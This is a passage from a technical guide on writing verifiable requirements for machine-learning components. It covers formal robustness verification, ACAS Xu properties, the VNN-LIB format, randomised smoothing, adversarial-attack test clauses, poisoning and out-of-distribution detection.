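The requirement has to specify how to measure the distance. *Formal Specifications for Neural Network Properties*, an online guide, lists three common measures. If 100 pixel values each change by 0.01, the largest single change (L∞) is 0.01, the Euclidean distance (L2) is 0.1 and the sum of the changes (L1) is 1.

The requirement also needs separate values for ε and δ. RBC Borealis' *Machine Learning Certification* illustrates the property near *x* = 1, using the function *y* = *x*² as the model and 0.3 for both values. At *x′* = 1.3 the output is 1.69, a change of 0.69, which exceeds δ, so the property fails. With δ = 0.3, it holds only for ε up to about 0.14. Using one number for both makes even less sense when the input is in metres and the output in degrees.

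Local robustness concerns only one input and, like invariance, doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. A requirement can deal with both problems by setting a minimum certified accuracy, which is the share of a test population for which the model is correct and the verifier proves local robustness.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report accuracy and certified accuracy for networks that classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One network classified 83.5% of the images correctly. When every colour value could change by up to 2 of its 255 steps, its certified accuracy was 66.0%. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, so more computing could raise the certified accuracy to at most 72.6%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, had an accuracy of 57.2% and a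 certified accuracy of 35.5%. A team that asks for a larger ε should therefore expect to lose some ordinary accuracy.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). This network has two of them:

*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − *x*), for *x* between 0 and 1

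Suppose the requirement is that *y* is at most 1.2. Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, calculates the range of each part in turn. The first ReLU's input, 2*x* − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's input, 1 − *x*, lies between 0 and 1, and so does its output. The sum is therefore between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the requirement. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two outputs as independent, even though the first reaches 1 only at *x* = 1, where the second is 0.

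Splitting the region at *x* = 0.5, where 2*x* − 1 changes sign, solves the problem:

- For *x* from 0 to 0.5, the first term is 0, so *y* = 1 − *x*, which lies between 0.5 and 1.
- For *x* from 0.5 to 1, neither ReLU changes its input, so *y* = (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*) = *x*, which also lies between 0.5 and 1.

The true range is 0.5 to 1, which proves the requirement. To find it, the verifier has to simplify the formula in the upper half before calculating the range. Without that simplification, interval arithmetic would give 0 to 1.5 there, and the verifier would need two further splits, at 0.75 and 0.875, to bring the upper bound below 1.2.

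Straight-line bounds can prove the requirement without any split. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. With *z* = 2*x* − 1, that line is *x*, so *y* ≤ *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1. ReLU(*z*) is also at least α*z* for any α between 0 and 1. Choosing α = 0.5 gives *y* ≥ (*x* − 0.5) + (1 − *x*) = 0.5, whereas α = 0 or α = 1 gives only *y* ≥ 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for slopes that give tight bounds and splits the problem when the bounds are still too loose.

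Splitting can take very long in the worst case, because a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified networks with 300 ReLUs, an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. The networks replaced a lookup table of advice in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for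 weak and strong turns to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unknown for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
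| 3 and 4. In certain situations with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region, such as a strong right turn for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unknown |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

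The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault in the network, because its advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 came from a fault in the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The team later judged this acceptable.

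Property 1 also shows why a requirement has to specify normalisation. Its limit is 1500 in the original units, but the networks produce normalised scores, calculated by subtracting 7.52 from the original score and dividing the result by 373.95. The limit in the benchmark file is therefore (1500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.99. If an engineer copied 1500 into the file, the verifier would check a limit of about 561,000 in the original units. It would probably report a proof, but that proof would not establish the required limit of 1500.

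The same applies to ε. In the normalised inputs, a change of 0.1 is about 6,000 feet of distance, 36 degrees of angle or 110 feet per second of the aircraft's own speed. An engineer who reads only "robust for ε = 0.1" can't tell whether that is strict or lenient.

A complete version of property 1 could read:

> For every input in which the intruder is 55,948 to 60,760 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, the score for "clear of conflict" shall be at most 1500. The score is the network's output multiplied by 373.95, plus 7.52. The verifier shall prove this for each of the 45 networks within 116 seconds, and a result of "unknown" counts as a failure.

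The 116-second limit comes from the 2026 competition, in which three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of property and network within that time. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours for property 1 alone, on the 41 networks for which they could prove it.

### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the property from a file in VNN-LIB. For the hand-worked network, the VNN-LIB file (version 1.0) would be:

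```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.2))
```

The last line negates the requirement, because the file describes a counterexample. The answer "unsat" means that no input satisfies every line, which proves the property. "Sat" means that the verifier has found a counterexample. An engineer who wrote the requirement in the last line, as `(<= Y_0 1.2)`, would get "sat" for a network that always meets it. For the local robustness of a classifier, the last part lists every other class and is satisfied if the network chooses any of them.

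Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the verifiers differed slightly in what they accepted. It also couldn't describe two runs of one network, so it couldn't express monotonicity, which compares the outputs for two inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, checks data types and allows several networks in one query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives these queries a precise meaning even though ONNX has no formal semantics.

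The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks in the new format, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. An engineer could also use such queries to seek a proof that a trained model and its converted version never differ by more than the permitted amount.

### What verifiers settled in 2026

The competition's regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The third-placed verifier settled 79%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

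| Task | Parameters | Region or property | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties above | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs; monotonicity; output ranges | 62 of 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Limits on violations of physical constraints | 68 of 69 | 62 | 6 |
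| Photographs, 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Small changes to every pixel | 177 of 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of 1 to 15 steps to every pixel | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |

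A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for a network with 138 million parameters but only 62% for transformers (the type of network behind language models) about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the size of the region and the functions inside the network. The percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the instances. For several image benchmarks, they removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the percentages would probably be higher for ordinary images.

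Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, and a verifier with a faulty output routine gave 955. Errors can also go unnoticed. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The proposers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored the same. A safety requirement can sensibly name the verifier and its version and require agreement from a second, independently written one. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

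Rounding can also make a verdict ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so one verifier could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and the organisers could count both as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input limits exactly. If its output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still earned points but couldn't overturn another verifier's proof.

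Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the product rounds as it computes. An engineer can allow for this by proving a stricter limit. If rounding can change *y* by at most 0.008, a proof that *y* ≤ 1.192 in exact arithmetic is enough to meet the requirement that *y* ≤ 1.2.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for much larger models because it needs only their answers, not their internal calculations. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each one, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent class. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed model. Suppose the noise in each input value is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most frequent class has a probability of at least *p*, which is more than one half. Then no change to the input with a Euclidean length below *R* can alter the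 smoothed model's answer:

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326 and *R* is about 1.16.

The worst case is a model with a flat boundary between the classes. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away. Moving the input that distance toward the boundary lowers the probability of the class to 50%. Any other model with the same percentage tolerates at least as large a change.

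The certificate is statistical because *p* is estimated from a sample. If the model assigns all 299 noisy copies to a class the testers chose beforehand, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99, by the same calculation as for the 299 runway images. *R* grows slowly with more copies. Using 2,995 would raise it to 1.55, and using about 3 million would raise it to 2.38. The 5% risk applies to each input, so a team that certifies thousands of images needs a much higher confidence level.

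In a colour photograph with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1.16 can turn one value from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, it alters each value by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps between 0 and 1. The model has to recognise objects through noise with σ = 0.5, which is far stronger than this change.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so the product has to use that model. SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, took up to 52 milliseconds for one image, so 299 runs in succession could take more than 15 seconds. A requirement that relies on smoothing therefore has to state σ, *R*, the confidence level, the number of copies and the time allowed.

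### Do provable properties matter?

Critics object that engineers can seldom prove the properties they need to know about. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that most verification research uses simple models, while language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and that few methods cover a whole system. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that camera images also lack a usable precondition, because no definition covers every possible appearance of a runway. Engineers therefore prove robustness around particular images.

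Those regions can be too small to be useful. One competition benchmark covers a robot's camera that moves by amounts such as 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 instances, but a real robot's camera shakes far more than these amounts. The requirement on adversarial inputs deals separately with whether an attacker would keep to such small changes.

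The objection is much weaker for models with a few physical inputs. "Never advise 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is close and directly ahead" is a safety requirement as an engineer would write it, and the proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range. The competition also includes controllers for which the verifier has to prove that the system stays within safe limits when it starts from any state in a region. Proofs of output ranges are also useful because they can show that a run-time range check will never reject an output.

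Some researchers extend this to images by placing an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The precondition is then a range of distances instead of pixel values. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 instances, finding counterexamples in 12 of them. These proofs cover only pictures the generator can draw, so someone still has to show that real camera images resemble them.

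Even a meaningful proof about a model doesn't establish that the system is safe. The ACAS Xu proofs concern the advice, not whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with separate work that identifies the situations in which collisions cannot occur. For the pedestrian detector, a proof can establish that the confidence stays between 0 and 1, or that the detections in certain recorded images remain after a stated change in brightness. It can't replace the test with 915 encounters per group, because no precondition defines a pedestrian.

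## Specifying the response to adversarial inputs

A tolerance for average performance gives little protection against someone who chooses the input. Suppose a car's camera misreads one speed-limit sign in 1,000. An attacker who tries 1,000 different signs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the camera misreads (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The attacker can then put up copies of that sign, and the camera will probably misread most of them.

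If the attacker can also alter the image, accuracy on ordinary inputs does not predict how well the model will do. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, includes a network trained by standard methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. It classifies 94.78% of the test images correctly, but none of them when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

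The requirement "The model shall be robust to adversarial attack" is not verifiable, and the word "adversarial" is ambiguous. Vidot and colleagues, writing about aircraft certification, use "adversarial robustness" to mean local robustness, and they include noise and sensor malfunctions as input changes. Under that definition, a supplier could test a model with random noise and claim to meet the requirement, even if nobody had tried to make the model fail.

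### A clause for a road-sign reader

A verifiable clause starts from a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and number of attempts. The table contains a full clause for a car whose camera reads speed-limit signs and sets the speed limiter. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To make the car adopt a higher speed limit than the sign shows |
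| Knowledge | The model's parameters, its training data and every defence |
| Permitted change | Flat stickers on at most 10% of the sign's face, provided that at least 19 of 20 drivers still read the sign correctly |
| Attempts | Any number of trials on a copy of the system within 12 weeks, then three finished designs for each sign |
| Metric | The share of signs for which at least one of the three designs achieves the goal |
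| Limit | Less than 5%; a system that breaks this limit shall have at most a 5% chance of passing |
| Required response | Adopt the limit shown or withhold the reading. After withholding it, use the lower of the previous limit and the map's limit within 0.5 seconds, and record the image. Withhold at most 1% of readings of unaltered signs |
| Test method | Testers independent of the developers attack 234 signs of types drawn at random from the intended market, on a test track, with designs adapted to the system's defences. The system passes if they succeed with at most 6 signs. A separate test of 299 unaltered signs allows no withheld readings |
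| Retesting | After every change to the model or its defences, and at least every 12 months |

**Goal.** *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes attacks on integrity (wrong outputs), availability (no timely output) and privacy. The clause covers a single integrity goal. Making the car read 50 as 30 would not count as a success, because sudden slowing is a different hazard and needs its own limit.

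**Knowledge.** Vassilev and colleagues explain that keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection, because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to a model and an attack prepared on one model often works on another. Anyone can also buy the car that contains the model. Vassilev and colleagues still consider attacks without inside knowledge the most practical kind, and a manufacturer may want to assume that attackers know nothing about the model because its parameters are secret. If the testers have full knowledge of the model, the result doesn't depend on that secrecy. The invented runway clause, with its 100 printed panels, assumed an attacker without access to the model. Such an attacker could still prepare the panels on a substitute model, so the testers would have to do the same, or they would be testing a weaker attacker than the clause describes.

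**Permitted change.** A sticker can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 255 steps, so a test limited to 8 steps provides no evidence about stickers. The condition about drivers excludes designs that turn a 30 into a convincing 80, which would mislead people too. The testers need real signs because some designs that succeed in an image file will fail on the road, where an attack has to work at different distances and angles, in different light and despite the camera's limitations.

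**Attempts.** If each design had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 5.9%. A system could therefore meet the 5% limit with one design per sign but exceed it with three. For an online service, the clause would instead limit the total queries across all the accounts an attacker could open.

**Metric.** Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model is still correct after the strongest permitted attack that the testers could find. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate don't add up to 100%, because the success rate covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones. The attack success rate is therefore 21%, but the model misclassifies 26% of all attacked images.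 It would meet a requirement that limits the attack success rate to 25%, but not one that limits the error rate under attack to 25%.

If the testers' attack works on exactly 5% of signs, the system has about a 5% chance of passing a test that uses 234 signs and allows up to 6 successful attacks. If the attack works on 2% of signs, the chance is about 81%. These figures account for chance in which signs are drawn, but not for the testers' skill.

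The metric is also an average over signs, but a real attacker can choose the sign. If the attack works on 2% of signs, an attacker who examines 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one vulnerable sign. The 5% limit therefore restricts the share of signs that are vulnerable but doesn't stop an attacker from finding one. If even one success is unacceptable under the hazard analysis, the protection has to come from outside the model. For example, ordinary software could reject any reading more than 10 mph above the speed limit on the map.

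### Choosing the response

The required response is a design decision, and each option leaves the attacker something to gain.

| Response | Cost | What the attacker can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the correct output | The hardest to achieve; often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs | A wrong output without any warning when the attack works |
| Abstain | The system also rejects some ordinary inputs | The power to switch the function off |
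| Raise an alarm | People have to investigate, mostly false alarms | A flood of alarms in which to hide a real attack |
| Hand over to a fallback | Someone has to build and maintain a second source or a safe action | The power to trigger the fallback where it does most harm |

Vassilev and colleagues report a result by Tramèr that reliable detection is equivalent to robust classification, so abstaining reliably is no easier than being right. Suppose a classifier labels every ordinary image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within 8 steps of an ordinary one. An engineer can use it to build a second classifier that never abstains and withstands changes of up to 4 steps. Given an altered image, the second classifier searches all images within 4 steps of it for one that the first classifier accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds, because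 the original image is within 4 steps and the first classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so its label is correct.

A supplier who claims to detect every change of up to 8 steps is also claiming that a classifier could, in principle, withstand changes of up to 4 steps, although the search it would need would take far too long for a product. Detection methods also have a poor record in practice. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published ones.

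False alarms are a problem even with a good detector. If 1 sign in 10,000 has been tampered with and the system withholds 1% of readings from unaltered signs, 10,000 signs produce about 100 needless rejections and at most one that is justified. A commercial detector of phishing pages had a better ratio, because attackers were active. It sent pages it was uncertain about to security analysts, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that about 100 of 4,600 such pages, or 1 in 46, were adversarial. At an assumed two minutes a page, the analysts would have spent about 90 minutes reviewing pages for each adversarial one.

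A fallback should do little harm when an attacker triggers it. In the road-sign clause, forcing the system to withhold a reading can only make the car keep its current speed limit or lower it. Emergency braking would be a dangerous fallback, because anyone could stop motorway traffic by putting a sticker on a sign. The clause doesn't limit how often attackers can force the system to withhold a reading, because removing the sign would have the same effect. A face-recognition gate at an airport does need a separate limit on forced abstentions, because a closed gate delays everyone behind it.

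The system must also respond on time when it is under attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which make a model slow or expensive to run. An attacker only needs to be able to send the model inputs. A timer outside the model should therefore start the fallback after 0.5 seconds, even if the model is still running.

### What a failed attack shows

Attacks can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, because testers may miss one with the methods and time they have. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, while a certificate provides a lower bound. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 32.64% of images correctly under attack, and its developers certified 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. For most models on RobustBench, only the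 upper bound is available.

The upper bound depends on the attack. AutoAttack, the standard suite, combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable test. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 classifiers with both a common single attack and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The 11 classifiers that scored lowest under the single attack scored 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. One model scored higher than another under the single attack (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

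A fixed suite can also miss weaknesses, because a defence may stop the attacks in the suite without making the model more robust. The table shows four defences that developers added to existing robust models, with robust accuracies from RobustBench's lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Defence and data | Model without it | With it, standard suite | With it, after further attacks |
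|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every defence seemed to improve the original model when tested with the suite, but scored below that model after further attacks. The original models may have faced fewer additional attacks, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the results no longer show an improvement.

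Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *RobustBench*, which documents the ranking, that the suite's estimates of robustness are mostly accurate if testers restrict the kinds of defence. Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that use randomness, run an optimisation for each input, or give attackers no useful signal about which changes affect the output. Such defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They still welcome attacks designed for a particular defence as a complement to the suite. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own defences, and point to a study in which Tramèr and others circumvented 13 defences.

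For a product, the suite can check each new version with little effort, while the acceptance test needs people who know the defence and adapt their attacks to it. The clause should also require a record of the methods they tried and the time they spent, because a pass after two days is weaker evidence than one after 12 weeks. The clause also needs a date, because a figure can fall on retesting even when the model is unchanged, as the first MeanSparse model's did, from 75.28% to 73.10%.

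### What limit can a classifier meet?

The next table gives some RobustBench standings. RobustBench lists ImageNet results separately, so the last row comes from *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. "Clean accuracy" means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Data and permitted change per colour value | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
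| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | Most robust (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | Most robust with clean accuracy above 95% (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | An early robust model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 of 255 steps | Most robust (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 steps | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% (suite only) |

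The ImageNet figure may be too high, since further attacks lowered all three MeanSparse results in the earlier table. It was also measured against input changes only half as large as those used for the CIFAR figures. The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024, so the list may not reflect the latest progress.

No listed model would therefore meet a clause requiring 95% robust accuracy at 8 steps, even on tiny photographs in ten classes. Reducing the permitted change would make the limit easier to meet, but would protect the public only if attackers also kept to smaller changes. The team still has to derive the limit from the hazard. If the hazard analysis allows one wrong output in 1,000 attacks and the model is wrong in 26%, another part of the system has to stop all but about 1 in 263 of the wrong outputs. If no other component can do that, the team should change the system's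 design instead of relaxing the limit.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust models mostly come from adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. This training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent.

One explanation is that ordinary models rely on patterns that people don't notice and attackers can easily change. Suppose an object's outline identifies it in 90% of images, and no permitted change can disguise the outline. Faint textures identify it in 98% of images, but an attacker can always reverse them. A model that uses the textures has 98% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while a model that uses only the outline has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy.

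Sometimes the conflict is logically unavoidable. If two images of different classes are at most 16 steps apart, some third image is within 8 steps of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. But photographs of different objects usually differ by much more than 16 steps, so this can't explain most of the loss.

The ranking is evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Between 2018 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 models improved from 87.14% to 93.68% in clean accuracy and from 44.04% to 73.71% in robust accuracy. The most robust model was trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images, and its clean accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points below the ordinary network's. Two systems that combine an ordinary network with a robust one exceed that baseline, with clean accuracies of about 95.2% and robust accuracies of 68% to 70%.

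The loss of clean accuracy depends, however, on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The ordinary network in the ranking is older and smaller, and much better ordinary classifiers exist. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* reports clean accuracy between 50% and 84% for robust models, against 93.58% for its ordinary reference model. The combined systems also scored about 4 to 6 points lower on robust accuracy than the most robust model. The evidence suggests that better data and larger networks reduce the trade-off, but a team choosing among today's best models still has to give up some clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy, or vice versa.

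A requirement should set limits on both clean and robust accuracy and apply them to the same frozen model. Otherwise a supplier could report the clean accuracy of one version and the robust accuracy of another. The same model also has to meet the weather requirements. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, and the three robust models 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across the kinds of image degradation in that collection, but a better average isn't enough for a car that has to operate in fog.

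### Are tiny changes the real threat?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that research on imperceptible changes rarely addresses a realistic threat. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over and has no reason to keep the change invisible. An attacker may not need to alter anything, because some ordinary inputs already cause errors. A model with a clean accuracy of 93.68% misclassifies about one unaltered image in 16. A defence that reduces clean accuracy gives this attacker more images to choose from.

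Vassilev and colleagues describe incidents that support the objection. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, using methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors said a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get past its face recognition in a $2.5 million fraud. The adversarial phishing pages relied on simple edits such as cropping, masking and blurring, not on mathematically optimised changes.

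Researchers give several reasons for studying small changes. Nobody disputes the right answer after a change of 8 steps, so they can measure robustness on thousands of images without asking people to judge each one. Engineers also have little reason to trust a model under a larger change if it fails under such a small one. Croce and colleagues list benefits of this robustness beyond resisting attacks, including better robustness to kinds of change that were absent from training. Some attackers do need to keep the change small, such as a seller whose altered product photograph must get past a filter and still attract buyers.

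These replies justify small-change tests as a minimum standard and a way to compare models. They don't show that 8 steps is the right permitted change for a product, and the fog results show that robustness to small changes doesn't always carry over to other conditions. The permitted change should be based on what an attacker could do and would still find useful. For a filter that blocks prohibited images, the clause could allow cropping, blurring and masking as long as 19 of 20 people can still tell what the image shows. If attackers can also submit image files directly, the team can add a small-change test.

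### Attacks that an input clause leaves out

The road-sign clause assumes that the attacker acts after training and changes only the sign. In the NIST taxonomy, attackers may also control training data, labels, source code or the model itself. The table lists attacks that need separate requirements, with their identifiers from that taxonomy.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What a companion requirement could cover |
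|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Corrupts training data so that the whole model performs badly | The ordinary performance test, which usually reveals it |
| Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | Corrupts training data so that the model fails on a few chosen inputs | Access to training data and checks on its origin |
| Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Teaches the model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears | The same, and an inspection of the trained model |
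| Supply-chain attack (NISTAML.05) | Tampers with a model or component before the developer receives it | Approved suppliers and checks that files are unchanged |
| Model extraction (NISTAML.031) | Uses queries to learn about the model | The number of queries and the detail in the outputs |

Citations of these identifiers should also name the edition, because the web page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has carried a notice since June 2025 about an error on one of the index pages. The taxonomy also includes prompt injection, in which a language model reads text containing hostile instructions.

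Performance tests and attacks on the inputs are both unlikely to find targeted poisoning. A random test seldom includes any of the few affected inputs, and a single failure would not change the result when a test of 915 cases allows 51 failures. A backdoor is also hard to find, because the testers don't know the pattern that triggers it. Researchers have triggered backdoors in face recognition with ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a defender can't distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without making further assumptions about the attack.

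Requirements on the training data have to cover this gap. One could read:

> Before training, the developer shall record the supplier, the date of receipt and a cryptographic hash of every training file. The training software shall reject any file whose hash differs from the record. Two people shall approve each new supplier.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Hashes are particularly useful for large image collections, which are often lists of links to servers that other people control. If the list includes a hash for each image, the developer can tell whether someone has replaced an image since the list was published. A hash can't reveal that someone poisoned a file before the hash was recorded, so the developer also has to inspect new data, for example by checking whether accuracy falls when training includes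 a particular batch.

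## Specifying the response to inputs outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution input, whether accidental or deliberate, is unlike the inputs developers used to train and test a model. An animal on the road, ice on a lens or an unusual jacket can produce one. The model still gives an output, sometimes with high confidence, so the requirement has to state what the system must do with such inputs.

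Whether an input is familiar to the model doesn't determine whether it lies inside the operational design domain. The table therefore separates four cases, using SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, as the example. SMIRK's domain is driving on rural roads in clear daytime weather at up to 70 km/h.

| Input | Example | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and inside the domain | An adult in ordinary clothes crosses the road | Meet the performance limits and reject very few such inputs |
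| Rare but inside the domain | A road worker crosses, and the training data contain no work clothes | Meet the same limits; a rejection counts as a missed pedestrian |
| Outside the domain and visibly different | Night or heavy fog | Withhold the output and start the fallback |
| Outside the domain but similar to the training data | The car is travelling at 90 km/h on a clear day | Start the fallback, using a signal other than the image |

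A monitor that checks for unfamiliar images can help in fog, but it does harm if it rejects an image of a road worker. It can't help when the vehicle is travelling at 90 km/h, because the images look the same as at 70 km/h. Comparing the speedometer reading with the specified maximum speed is enough to detect that case.

One SMIRK requirement is that the component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The component can't determine which of its detections are false, so in practice it rejects anything that differs from the training data, including people. Borg and colleagues also leave the boundary of the domain unclear. Their operating conditions exclude every object except a single pedestrian, but their data specification describes cones and boxes as objects that can appear in the domain.

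Unfamiliar inputs can also resemble familiar ones in the model's internal features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A detector using those features had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one.

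### A detection clause

A verifiable clause names the unfamiliar inputs that count, the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the permitted delay, the fallback and the state that the system must reach. For the runway detector, whose domain is daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility of at least 5 km, it could read:

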